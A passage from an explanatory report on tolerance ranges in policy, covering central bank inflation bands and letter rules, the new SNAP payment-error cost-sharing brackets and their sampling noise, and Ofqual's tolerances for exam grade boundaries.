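| 2.9% | 3.20% | 4.35% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 3.1% | 3.25% | 4.65% | 3.25% | 4.65% |

The "eventually" columns assume that inflation stays where it is. A rise in inflation from 2.9% to 3.1% adds 0.3 percentage points to the eventual interest rate under the ordinary rule, and 1.65 points under the rule with the range. Data revisions or measurement errors can easily be as large as that 0.2-point rise. In Sweden, the sampling error in the price index alone is about 0.3 points either way.

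If a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged while inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, even if inflation stays inside the range. The real cost of a loan is roughly its interest rate minus inflation. At a 3% interest rate, a rise in inflation from 2% to 2.9% cuts that cost from 1% to 0.1%. To counter the rise in inflation, the bank must raise its rate by more than inflation has risen, which economists call the Taylor principle.

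Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron (2021), in *Inflation tolerance ranges in the New Keynesian model*, show that when people base their decisions on what they expect, a central bank that does not respond to inflation inside its range cannot rule out self-fulfilling rises in inflation, even if it promises to respond strongly outside the range. If households and firms come to expect higher inflation, for any reason or none, the real cost of borrowing falls, they spend more, and prices rise as they expected. Le Bihan and colleagues conclude that a tolerance range should never be a zone of inaction.

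In a milder version, the bank reacts weakly to inflation inside the range and strongly outside it. *Inflation Tolerance Bands and Private Sector Beliefs* (Milani, 2025) summarises the steep trade-off that Le Bihan and colleagues found. If a bank cuts its response inside the range from 1.5 points of interest per point of inflation to 1, it must raise its response outside from 1.5 to 2.75 to keep inflation equally stable. Such a bank would want its rate 0.9 points above normal at 2.9% inflation, but about 3 points above at 3.1%, so interest rates would swing more than under the ordinary rule.

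The result comes from a simple model that leaves out the reasons a bank might want a range. If each rate change causes a fixed loss, for example, it can sometimes be better to leave the rate alone, as in the formula for the width that minimizes losses. Orphanides and Wieland (2000) studied a bank that does not mind small misses. Even that bank should respond a little when inflation is inside the range, because the next shock might push it out.

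Central banks seem to respond to inflation even when it is within their target range. Milani estimated how the central banks of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden set interest rates, and found that they responded to inflation inside their bands at least as strongly as outside. His explanation for the weaker response outside is that large misses often come from shocks that the banks expect to pass. When he used expected inflation instead of current inflation, the two responses were about equal. Chung and colleagues found no central bank that publicly describes its range as one of indifference, though they thought the Swiss central bank came close in practice.

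The public may not pay much attention to the edges either. Milani's model fitted forecasters' surveys better when people in the model ignored the band than when they expected different behaviour inside and outside it. Earlier studies he cites had mixed results. Ehrmann (2021) found that bands and ranges usually steadied short-term expectations better than single-number targets did, while Castelnuovo and colleagues (2003) found no substantial difference in long-term expectations.

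This evidence suggests that the Federal Reserve's fear in 2020 that people would mistake a range for indifference was somewhat exaggerated, but it is limited because it comes from four countries with long-established bands. Most of the other banks introduced their bands when they first adopted inflation targets, as Chung and colleagues point out. The Federal Reserve would have introduced one after years of inflation below target, when people had more reason to suspect that the range was an excuse for missing it.

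### When the target changes the data

Central banks choose their rules partly by studying how the economy behaved in the past. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. He was referring to the link between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which seemed dependable until governments tried to use it to guide policy. His warning became known as Goodhart's law.

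The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that an equation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies directly to the simulations of an indifference range. Chung and colleagues, for example, assumed that people's long-run expectation of inflation moves 5% of the way towards actual inflation each quarter. Under that assumption, a year of inflation one percentage point too high raises the expectation by about 0.19 points.

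At best, the 5% describes people who are used to a bank that responds to inflation. If the bank announced that it would ignore anything between 1% and 3%, they would have good reason to watch prices more closely. If the 5% rose to 20%, the same year of high inflation would raise their expectation by 0.59 points. A simulation that still used 5% would make the new policy look about three times safer than it was.

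When a policy works well, its effect can also be hard to see in the data. If a central bank offset every shock perfectly, its records would show interest rates moving up and down while inflation stayed at 2%. A program trained on those records could estimate that interest rates have no effect on inflation and recommend leaving them unchanged. Similarly, if a benefits office's inspectors always caught problems before they affected the error rate, a program could estimate that inspections have no effect.

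Governments can also move the price index without changing the underlying pressure on prices. In his April letter, Bailey expected a government package to lower household energy bills in the second quarter of 2026. Ministers had good reasons to help with energy bills regardless of the inflation target, but the package also brought measured inflation closer to the threshold at which a letter is due.

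### How long inflation may stay off target

Interest rates act slowly, which makes it hard for a central bank to correct every miss of its inflation target at once. Suppose that raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.2 points this year and 0.4 points next year, and that a shock adds one point to inflation for a single year.

The bank must raise its rate by five points to cancel the shock within the year. The next year the shock has gone, but the delayed effect of the increase pulls inflation two points below target. The bank must then hold its rate ten points below normal to cancel that effect, and twenty points above normal the year after. Economists call this instrument instability. If the bank had done nothing, inflation would have returned to target in the second year.

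Central banks give themselves time to bring inflation back to target, and a computer told to hit 2% every quarter would be dangerous. The Bank of Canada typically allows six to eight quarters, and the Riksbank aims to be fairly close to target in two years. The European Central Bank specifies only "the medium term".

In Britain, the governor's open letter to the Chancellor must set out why inflation has moved, what the Bank is doing about it, and when the Bank expects inflation to return to 2%. HM Treasury (2025) published one such exchange in June 2025. Bailey (2025) reported inflation of 3.8% for August in his letter of 18 September, and Bailey (2025) reported 3.2% for November in his letter of 18 December. No letter was due for February 2026, when inflation was 3.0%, at the limit. Inflation rose to 3.3% in March, which led to the letter of 30 April, and the Chancellor replied the same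 day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026).

The governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026). Inflation had risen to 3.1% in August.

The April letter explained the causes in detail but gave no date for inflation to return to target. The Bank had kept its rate at 3.75%, and Bailey wrote that inflation would return to 2% "sustainably in the medium term". He expected it to rise further before the end of the year. In May he called it appropriate to tolerate inflation above target for a time while the economy was weak, according to The Independent's *Bank of England can tolerate inflation above 2% target, says Bailey* (2026). By September the Bank expected inflation to peak at slightly over 4% in early 2027. Because the letter had set no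 deadline, nobody could say that this forecast broke a promise.

India's trigger is slower. The target is 4%, with a band from 2% to 6%, and by law the Reserve Bank of India has missed the target only when average inflation is outside the band for three quarters in a row. The bank must then report to the government on the causes, its remedy and when it expects inflation to return to target. This first happened in 2022, and the government did not publish the report.

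Waiting for three quarters avoids false alarms from a bad harvest or a brief jump in the oil price, but a real problem can last nine months before anyone has to explain it. Inflation could stay at 5.9% for years without counting as a failure. A single month can trigger the British rule, so it produces more letters, and each one probably gets less attention.

Davig and Foerster (2023), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy with Inflation Bands and Horizons*, propose a remedy for vague promises. Whenever inflation leaves the band, the bank should state how long it expects the return to take. Their 2022 paper shows how much such a statement can reveal. In its simplest model, after a disturbance of size *τ*, of which a share *ρ* survives each period, inflation is expected to be a distance *μ* from target after *N* periods:

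$$\mu = \frac{\rho^{N}\,\tau}{\alpha - \rho}$$

Here *α* is how much the bank raises its rate for each point of inflation. Suppose a one-point disturbance fades by 10% each period. A bank with an *α* of 1.46 gets within half a point of target in 12 periods, while one with an *α* of 1.27 takes 16. If a bank says "within half a point in 12 periods", the public can work out how strongly it intends to respond to inflation. If it says "in the medium term", which could mean anything from 12 to 16 periods, they cannot tell which of these two policies it is following. The formula also shows why the band is necessary. Because *μ* never quite reaches zero, a bank that promised exactly 2% could not honestly give a date for reaching it.

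The public can then compare the stated times with what happened. Davig and Foerster tried this on American data from 1995 to 2019, using a hypothetical band of a quarter of a percentage point either side of 2%. The longest spells outside the band lasted ten quarters. When the simulated bank followed its announced policy, its forecasts were wrong in both directions and the average error was close to zero. When it announced a tough policy but carried out a softer one, inflation on average returned more than four months later than promised.

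A single late return to target is weak evidence that a bank made a mistake. The forecasts missed badly from 2014, when oil prices fell and investment slowed, and the bank in the simulation had done nothing wrong. A bank might also protect itself by always announcing a long wait, though repeated early returns would reveal this. The harder problem is that people may judge the shock differently from the bank. If households expect it to last longer than the bank does, they will take the same promise as a sign of tougher policy than the bank intends. Even so, Bailey's April letter would have been far easier to judge if it had stated when inflation would return to target, and the Bank already makes the forecasts it would need to do this.

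### Who sets the target and who pursues it

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own target. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to set the interest rate, or whatever other tool it uses, to reach a target that someone else may have set. Debelle and Fischer favoured giving central banks instrument independence but not goal independence, so that elected politicians would decide the goal but could not manipulate the rate before an election.

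In Britain, the Chancellor sets the inflation target every year, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed both the 2% target and the letter rule, and said that he supports the committee's operational independence. According to Chung and colleagues' survey, the finance minister and the central bank agreed the target between them in Canada and New Zealand, while the European Central Bank, the Riksbank and the Bank of Japan had each set their own. In the United States, Congress requires the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve defined stable prices as 2% inflation.

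The division is less clear in practice. According to ABC Money, the Bank of England has said that its instructions can be read as allowing almost complete discretion when inflation is close to target and shocks are small. When shocks are large, the committee also decides how quickly to bring inflation back to target. Doing so in one year instead of three usually means fewer jobs in the meantime. The Chancellor's 2% target does not determine how many jobs a faster return is worth, so unelected officials make a choice that is at least partly political.

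Committees make this decision by voting. In September 2026 the Bank of England's committee voted six to three to keep the rate at 3.75%, with the minority preferring 4%, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026). All nine members had the same target, but they disagreed about how long the energy shock would last, how far it would spread to wages, and how much risk to accept in waiting to find out. A formula like the one above would have produced a single answer, but only after someone had chosen its numbers. Davig and Foerster note that no central bank follows such a rule mechanically.

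## What do error limits do to a benefit programme?

States decide which households qualify for SNAP, the United States' food-aid programme, and how much each one gets, following federal rules. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, which *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) puts at $95.8 billion for 42.4 million people in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025. From October 2027, states that make too many payment errors will have to pay part of the cost, whereas the governor of the Bank of England only has to write a letter when inflation strays too far from its target.

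Supporters of the new rule expect it to make payments more accurate, while critics expect states to turn away people who are entitled to help. Both arguments depend on which mistakes the official error rate includes.

### How auditors calculate the error rate

Each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and its reviewers interview people again to work out what each household should have received. A review takes about nine hours, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*. In fiscal 2023 reviewers covered 45,467 cases, out of 22.2 million households. Federal staff then review about a third of the sample again and adjust the state's error rate if their findings differ. They also estimate the errors in cases that reviewers could not finish.

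The payment error rate *R* is the total of the errors divided by the total of the benefits paid:

$$R = \frac{\sum f(B_i)}{\sum B_i}$$

Here *B_i* is the benefit that household *i* received, and *f(B_i)* is how far that benefit was above or below the correct amount, except that it is set to zero if the household is eligible and the difference is no larger than a dollar tolerance. USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) raised this tolerance from $57 to $58 a month.

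A family that is owed $300 and receives $350 adds nothing to the state's errors, because the $50 difference is within the $58 tolerance. If it receives $360, the whole $60 counts, not just the $2 above the tolerance. Any payment to an ineligible household counts in full, however small. A family that is owed $300 and receives nothing is left out of the formula, because the sample includes only households that get benefits.

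### The cut-offs and the bills

Congress set the new cost shares in *Public Law 119–21* (2025). The table's third column shows the number of states in each bracket in fiscal 2025, from Bergh and Rosenbaum's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* (2026). The last column applies each share to Colorado, where their estimates imply benefits of about $1.4 billion a year.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in fiscal 2025 | Colorado's yearly bill |
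|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 | $70 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 | $140 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | 13 | $210 million |
| 13⅓% or more | 0% during a delay, then 15% | 6, and Washington, D.C. | $0 during the delay |

The statute grants the delay if a state's error rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20%, so the cut-off is 13⅓%. Many press accounts round this to 13.33%, which is just too low to qualify because 1.5 times 13.33% is 19.995%. Ballotpedia gives 13.34%, the lowest rate with two decimals that qualifies. The 5% share starts at a rate of exactly 6%.

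For fiscal 2028, the first year of payments, a state can use its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. After that, the law uses the rate from three years earlier. A state that qualifies for the delay on its 2025 rate starts paying in fiscal 2029 at the earliest, and one that qualifies on its 2026 rate starts in fiscal 2030.

USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the rate and underpayments 1.33. Most states therefore start well above the limit. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a think tank that opposes the new rule, estimate that it would move about $9 billion of costs to the states in its first year.

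Colorado's error rate was 10.09%, so it would owe about $210 million. At 9.99% it would have owed $140 million. That tenth of a point represents about $1.4 million in wrong payments a year but would cost the state $70 million. A single household in the review sample may account for the difference. States reviewed fewer than 900 cases each on average in 2023, and in a sample of that size, one ineligible household with an average benefit adds about 0.11 points to the rate before any federal adjustment.

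Near the upper cut-off, a slightly higher error rate can save a state money. New York's rate was 13.18%, and it would owe about $1.15 billion in fiscal 2028. A rate 0.16 points higher would have qualified it for the delay, and it would have owed nothing that year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and now faces a bill of about $100 million that it would have avoided at its old rate. The advantage is temporary, since from fiscal 2030 a rate of 14.33% would cost New Jersey three times as much as one of 6.86%. Corinth cites a report that Congress added the delay to win over the senators from Alaska, which has the highest error rate in the country.

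SNAP exceeds a second federal limit. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires programmes at significant risk of improper payments to report a rate below 10%. This limit applies to the Department of Agriculture, not the states. If the department exceeds it, an inspector general reports that it has not complied and the department must send Congress a plan, but there is no financial penalty. The national rate also has less sampling error than a single state's rate, because it pools the samples from every state.

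### How much is sampling chance?

The U.S. Code defines the payment error rate as a sum of point estimates, which are the best single figures a sample gives, without their margins of error. According to Bauer and Schanzenbach, the average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, and Alaska's is 3.9. The middle brackets are only two points wide. A control chart with limits at three standard errors would let the average state's rate vary by 3.3 points either way before anyone looked for a cause.

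Suppose a state's true rate is exactly 8%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Its estimate would fall between 6% and 8% in about 47% of samples, and between 8% and 10% in another 47%. In about 3.5% of samples the estimate would be below 6% and the state would pay nothing, and in another 3.5% it would be above 10% and the state would pay 15%. The state could get any of these four results without running the programme any better or worse.

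Bauer and Schanzenbach did a similar calculation for every state, using rates from fiscal 2023, the latest year with published standard errors. They centred a bell curve on each state's reported rate, used its standard error as the spread, and worked out how often a new sample would land in each bracket. Illinois had a rate of 9.91% and a standard error of 1.00, so a new sample would have had a 50.8% chance of giving it a 10% share and a 46.4% chance of giving it a 15% share. California was close to the upper cut-off, so it had a 52.1% chance of paying nothing during the delay and a 47.5% chance of paying 15%, or more than $2 billion. Only 11 states and Washington, D.C. had a 95% confidence interval that fell entirely in one bracket.

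This was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Illinois's true rate may not have been 9.91%, and Bauer and Schanzenbach acknowledge that extreme estimates are probably further from the average than the true rates are. Correcting for this would make states less likely to land in the outer brackets, especially those with small samples.

They also conclude that changes in a state's rate from one year to the next mostly reflect sampling chance. In Corinth's figures, a state's rate in 2024 explained 76% of the variation between states in 2025, so some states clearly make more errors than others. But a state can stay near 9% for years and still move between brackets. Between the two years, 52% of rates changed by less than one point and 77% by less than two. If no state's true rate had changed and every standard error were 1.1, chance alone would have produced about 48% and 80%. A typical change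 therefore looks like noise, although New Jersey's fall of 7.5 points is much too large to be explained that way.

An older penalty, which still applies, makes more allowance for chance. A state becomes liable only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. With a national rate of 10.62% and an average standard error, that means a rate of roughly 13% in both years. The rule's weakness is that the limit moves with the national average, so if every state got worse together, none would have to pay.

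Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost-sharing and pay for all benefits again. They argue that neither a delay nor confidence intervals would solve the problem, because a state could work hard to reduce errors and still see its rate go up. Their results are a strong argument against the present brackets, but a weaker one for repeal. A three-year average would cut the standard error from 1.1 to about 0.6. Four times as many reviews would halve it, for perhaps an extra $300 million a year, based on Bauer and Schanzenbach's estimate of current review costs.

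Congress could also replace the stepped rates with a gradual increase. If the state's share rose evenly from zero at a 6% error rate to 15% at a 12% error rate, a tenth of a point more error would cost Colorado about $3.5 million instead of $70 million. Whether states should pay for food aid at all is a separate question that can't be settled with better statistics.

Congress has not settled the future of SNAP's new payment error rule. *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (AEI, 2026) reports that the House passed a farm bill in April that kept the rule, while the Senate failed to pass its own even after agreeing to a delay. In December, 21 state attorneys general asked the incoming Democratic majority to repeal the rule or delay it for at least two years, partly because of chance variation in sampling (KJZZ, *Mayes, coalition of attorneys general ask incoming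 lawmakers to stop further SNAP*, 2026). The National Governors Association and eight other bodies signed a letter on the penalties the same week (*NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties*, 2026). Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes a delay because states with high error rates could keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

### What if Congress abolished the dollar tolerance?

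The 6% limit means little without the tolerance, which determines which errors count towards it. USDA lists a tolerance of $5 from 1979 to 1999, $50 in 2012 and 2013, and $37 in 2014. Since fiscal 2015 the tolerance has followed the Thrifty Food Plan, the government's estimate of the cost of a basic diet.

FGA (2025), an advocacy group that wants stricter welfare rules, argues that the tolerance hides much of the misspending. It cites a Government Accountability Office analysis of 2013 data, in which errors below the tolerance made up 38% of all misspent dollars. FGA also writes that states do not report these errors, but USDA's memo requires states to report errors of any size, even though errors below the tolerance do not count toward the error rate.

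Small errors can matter to the people affected. The average benefit in fiscal 2025 was about $188 per person a month, so someone who lives alone could get $58 too little, nearly a third of a typical benefit, without affecting the state's error rate.

An earlier House version of the 2025 budget law, the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, had a section called "Quality control zero tolerance", which is not in the final law. Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection* estimates what would happen if Congress abolished the tolerance. The researchers used public case records to calculate each state's error rate for fiscal 2023 with and without that year's $54 tolerance. They then added the difference to the state's official rate for 2024.

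The cost share would go up in 25 states. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 2022 records, it would go up in 24 of those states. The public records leave out ineligible households, but this should hardly change the result, because the tolerance never applied to them.

Abolishing the tolerance would not in itself correct any payments, but 25 states would owe more. States might then put more effort into finding small errors, but caseworkers who spend time on $10 mistakes have less time for $200 ones. To count every error without increasing the states' bills, Congress would also have to raise the 6% limit.

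### What the formula rewards

Corinth shows that adding a household to the programme lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. The critics' simplest argument, that a state can lower its rate by turning people away because a wrongful denial never counts as an error, is therefore only partly true. A state with a 10% rate would lower it by enrolling a pensioner with a fixed income and an expected error of 2%, but would raise it by enrolling a waiter whose hours change every week and whose expected error is 30%, even if the waiter is fully entitled to help.

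The danger is therefore greatest for people whose circumstances are hard to verify. Suppose 1,000 households in a state each receive $300 a month, and errors total $30,000, or 10% of benefits. Half of the errors come from 150 households with irregular earnings. If the state drives those 150 away with demands for paperwork, $15,000 of errors remain on $255,000 of benefits. The error rate falls to 5.9% and the state's share of the cost falls from 15% to zero, even though payments to the remaining 850 households are no more accurate than before.

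The formula also treats overpayments more leniently than underpayments, because an overpayment increases the total at the bottom of the fraction. For a large state with an error rate *R*, an overpayment does as much damage to the rate as an underpayment of $100 when it equals

$$100 \times \frac{1+R}{1-R}$$

dollars. At a rate of 10% this is $122, and at 15% it is $135. An overpayment within the tolerance even improves the rate, since it raises the total benefits and counts as no error at all.

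Suppose 900 of the 1,000 households receive the correct $300, and the other 100 are ineligible. The error rate is 10%. If the state pays each of the 900 an extra $58, it wastes another $52,200, but its error rate falls to 8.5%. Corinth points out that doing this on purpose would be illegal, but the formula gives officials little reason to worry about small overpayments. He suggests dividing the errors by the benefits that households should have received, so that the extra $52,200 would not change the rate.

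Officials used the formula to measure accuracy long before Congress used it to set each state's share of the costs, and under Goodhart's law such a measure becomes less reliable once money depends on it. Once states start paying, they will also have a direct reason to want fewer recipients. Corinth estimated that a 15% share would cost Arizona $293 million, based on its benefits in fiscal 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum later estimated about $200 million, because Arizona's caseload had fallen so much.

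One argument for the rule is that overpayments hurt the families who receive them. Angela Rachidi makes this case in AEI's article, noting that states must try to reclaim the money, often by cutting later benefits. Families typically have to repay even when the mistake was not theirs. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, state agencies' errors accounted for more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal 2023. The harm to families is a good reason to improve accuracy, but it does not justify turning a family away to avoid the risk of overpaying it.

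### Did the limits cause the fall in caseloads?

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. Arizona's caseload fell by half. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded more documents. Some applicants said they had to get a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived in their home. Others could not get through by phone for their required interview. Illinois and Georgia now make most households prove their eligibility twice as often.

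Critics also point out that SNAP participation fell more than the Congressional Budget Office expected. Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO’s Estimates* reports that the office predicted an average of 2.8 million fewer recipients in fiscal 2026, but the drop was on course to reach 4.5 million. The office had assumed that the cost-sharing rule would have no effect until 2028, so the article gives the rule as the most likely reason for the difference.

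That is plausible, but the rule would still account for only about 1.7 million of the 4.5 million. The same law extended work requirements and ended eligibility for many immigrants, and the budget office may have underestimated the effects of those changes. A 43-day government shutdown also disrupted SNAP in the autumn of 2025.

Corinth tested the critics' explanation by comparing states. States with error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from cutting errors in fiscal 2026, because a low rate could save them money in both of the first two years. States below 6% had less to gain, and those above 13.33% could expect the delay if they did nothing. If the rule had caused the fall in caseloads, caseloads should have dropped most in the middle group.

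| Error rate, fiscal 2024 | Reason to cut errors | States | Average fall in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker | 8 | 8.7% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 33 | 10.3% (9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | Little or none | 10, including Washington, D.C. | 7.2% |

Corinth's text gives 7.0% for the first group, but the state figures in his table average 8.7%. The correction supports his argument, since without Arizona the first two groups are almost the same. He also tracked caseloads month by month and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The result was the same when he used 2025 error rates or controlled for unemployment.

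The comparison cannot detect an effect that was the same in every state, as Corinth says. Officials in a state at 5.9% may be as worried about the limit as officials in a state at 8%. His figures hint at this. Caseloads fell by an average of 13.8% in Nevada, Utah and Nebraska, which were within half a point of the 6% limit in 2024, and by an average of 5.7% in the other five states below 6%. Eight states are too few to prove anything, but nearness to a cut-off may matter more than the three broad groups suggest.

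The evidence so far shows that states did not cut their caseloads in proportion to what they could save, but a general fear of the bills may still have made states stricter everywhere. Arizona's paperwork rules almost certainly caused some eligible people to lose their benefits, and the state has said it wants to get its error rate below 6%, but Arizona is too unusual to represent the whole country.

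The government already measures the harm more directly through the Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER), which covers cases in which a state wrongly refused or ended a household's benefits. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that CAPER carries no penalty comparable to the new cost shares. Adding one would be an obvious way to stop states from reducing overpayments by wrongly denying benefits. It would still miss some of the harm, because someone who gives up after hours on hold may never receive a decision for a reviewer to check.

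### Software that looks for errors

Most states have started with conventional changes. Corinth cites a survey of 39 states in which 74% had revised their interviews and added questions. Arizona also checks recipients' incomes more regularly.

Florida's legislature set aside $4 million in 2026 for a contractor to analyse eligibility decisions with machine learning, correct the wrong ones and identify their causes. The state did not sign the contract until 11 September, so its preliminary error rates for the months up to March and May 2026 cannot show whether the software works. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nonetheless reports that the effort seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect, because the rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61% between those two periods.

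The delay undermines the reason for buying the software. If Florida's final error rate for fiscal 2026 stays above 13⅓%, the state will owe nothing until fiscal 2030. If the software had been ready a year earlier and had brought the rate down to 13%, Florida would have owed about $900 million in each of the first two years.

A program that predicts payment errors also identifies the households that raise a state's error rate. A caseworker can telephone those households and correct their benefits, or send them another demand for documents and close the case if they miss the deadline. Either can lower the error rate. Most errors are honest mistakes, but automated systems elsewhere have treated discrepancies as fraud and accused innocent people. Florida's legislature, which receives the error rate every month, could also ask how many flagged households lost their benefits and how many of those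 were back on the programme within a few months.

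## How do exam regulators keep grades within tolerance?

An exam board in England sets grade boundaries after examiners have marked the papers, so it can choose how many of its students get an A. If it lowers the boundary by one mark, more students get the grade. A tolerance on exam results therefore limits a decision the board makes. An American state, by contrast, learns its food-aid error rate months after it has paid the benefits, so the limit on payment errors applies to something officials can only influence.

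Students in England take GCSEs at about 16, graded from 9 down to 1, and A levels at about 18, graded from A* down to E. Four competing boards set the exams and issued about 6.5 million results in summer 2025, according to their regulator, Ofqual (2025). Each board writes new papers every year, and some are harder than others, so a fixed pass mark would penalise students who sat a hard paper.

Examiners cannot easily correct for this by reading the scripts. They know roughly what work at a given grade looks like, but Ofqual's *Maintaining standards in summer 2019* (2019) explains that they struggle to choose between two adjacent marks because answers to an easy paper tend to look better than answers to a hard one, and because two students can reach the same total in very different ways. The boards therefore use a statistical prediction to guide the choice.

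### From earlier results to a grade boundary

Ofqual's *Levelling the playing field* (2017) sets out the method for A levels. Statisticians take students from an earlier reference year, group them by average GCSE score, and record what share of each group got each A level grade. Each exam board then applies those shares to its own entrants.

Suppose a board has 12,000 entrants in one subject, and three groups are enough to describe them:

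| GCSE results | Entrants | Share getting A or above in the reference year | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | 64% | 1,920 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 24% | 1,200 |
| Low | 4,000 | 6% | 240 |
| All | 12,000 | | 3,360 |

The prediction is 3,360 students, or 28.0%. A rival board with 2,000 high scorers, 5,000 in the middle and 5,000 low scorers would get a prediction of 23.2%. A board with stronger students can therefore award more As, which is why Ofqual rejects the charge that it hands out a fixed quota of grades. But the national total will barely move if the mix of students stays nearly the same.

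The prediction is for the whole group and does not determine any one student's grade. A student with poor GCSEs gets an A if her marks are above the boundary. The same boundary applies to students whose earlier results the board could not find.

Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026) required boards to base A level predictions on how students' 2023 A level results related to their 2021 GCSE results. GCSE predictions normally depend on tests that children take at 11, but the 2026 students had no results from these tests because of the pandemic. Boards instead used each school's 2024 GCSE results in the subject. If a board's schools had taken in more able pupils since then, its prediction would be too low.

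Predictions based on earlier results can be biased even when the data are good. TES's *How Ofqual’s grading system can produce inaccurate results* (2016) reported exam-board research finding that predictions were too low for exams with mostly high-attaining candidates and too high for those with mostly low-attaining ones. A likely reason is that earlier results measure ability imperfectly, so they understate how much two groups differ. Ofqual replied that, overall, the method could handle changing groups of students, but accepted that one English exam had been graded too leniently in 2014.

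Once the marks are in, the board looks for a boundary that gives a result near the prediction. Ofqual allows it some distance, which depends on how many of its students have earlier results to match:

| Matched entrants | Reporting tolerance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | None |
| 501 to 1,000 | 3 either way |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | 2 either way |
| 3,001 or more | 1 either way |

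"None" means that there is no limit, because a prediction for so few students is too unreliable to enforce. The other widths roughly follow the variation expected by chance. With a prediction of 28%, the standard error is 2.0 points for 501 students, 1.4 for 1,001 and 0.8 for 3,001, so the tolerance at the bottom of each bracket is between 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors. Limits this narrow would cause frequent false alarms in a factory, but an exam board can usually avoid one by moving the grade boundary.

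With 12,000 entrants, one percentage point is 120 students, so the board may award between 3,240 and 3,480 As without explaining itself. Suppose it has three candidate boundaries:

| Boundary for an A | Students at or above it | Share | Most subjects | Sciences and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 marks | 3,492 | 29.1% | Must explain | Must explain |
| 154 marks | 3,396 | 28.3% | Within tolerance | Within tolerance |
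| 155 marks | 3,312 | 27.6% | Within tolerance | Must explain |

The last column reflects a special rule for biology, chemistry, physics, French, German and Spanish. At grade A their tolerance extends only upwards, so in a subject with 12,000 entrants the board can exceed the prediction by one percentage point but must explain any shortfall. The rule came out of a long argument about whether these subjects are harder than others. Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in A level sciences and modern foreign languages* (2018) found that all six were of above-average difficulty on two statistical measures. But Ofqual questioned what those measures showed and saw no compelling case for regrading. It proposed the one-sided tolerance to keep grading in these subjects from becoming more severe.

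A one-sided rule could push grades up over the years, but small upward departures cannot accumulate while 2023 remains the reference year. If Ofqual later chose a year of generous grading as the reference, the next prediction would include that generosity.

There is no tolerance at A*, the top grade. In 2026, a board with enough strong candidates had to get as close as possible to the prediction or give a full technical explanation. Ofqual's *Summer 2025 data exchange procedures in England* (2025) still included a tolerance at that grade.

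Boards can stay within tolerance and still differ noticeably from each other. In A level media studies in 2016, one board finished 0.4 percentage points above its prediction at grade A and another finished 0.8 points below. Ofqual judged their standards to be aligned because both were within one point. Relative to their predictions, they were 1.2 points apart, and the rule would have allowed a gap of two. For a board with 3,000 students, 1.2 points is 36 people who got a B instead of an A, or the reverse.

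### What happens outside the tolerance

A board that wants to go outside the tolerance must send Ofqual its evidence. Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026) says the regulator judges each award (one board's results in one subject) on its own circumstances. For example, if examiners think the work at the suggested grade boundary is better than the previous summer's, the board has to consider whether students have really improved. Ofqual can also require a board to come into line with the others.

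Four Ofqual publications give counts for the years before the pandemic: *Trends in out of tolerance awards* (2015); *Summer 2016 GCSE, AS and A level awards* (2016); *Summer 2018 GCSE, AS and A level exams* (2018); and *Summer 2019 GCSE, AS, A level and level 3 project qualifications* (2019).

| Summer | Awards compared with a prediction | Outside the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 476 | 70 | 14.7% |
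| 2014 | 538 | 52 | 9.7% |
| 2015 | 517 | 50 | 9.7% |
| 2015, four main boards | 484 | 23 | 4.8% |
| 2016, four main boards | 526 | 33 | 6.3% |
| 2017, four main boards | 439 | 27 | 6.2% |
| 2018, four main boards | 347 | 23 | 6.6% |
| 2019, four main boards | 275 | 19 | 6.9% |

The last three rows use two different criteria. Newly reformed exams had no tolerance in their first two years, so Ofqual counted any of their awards that was not as close as possible to its prediction.

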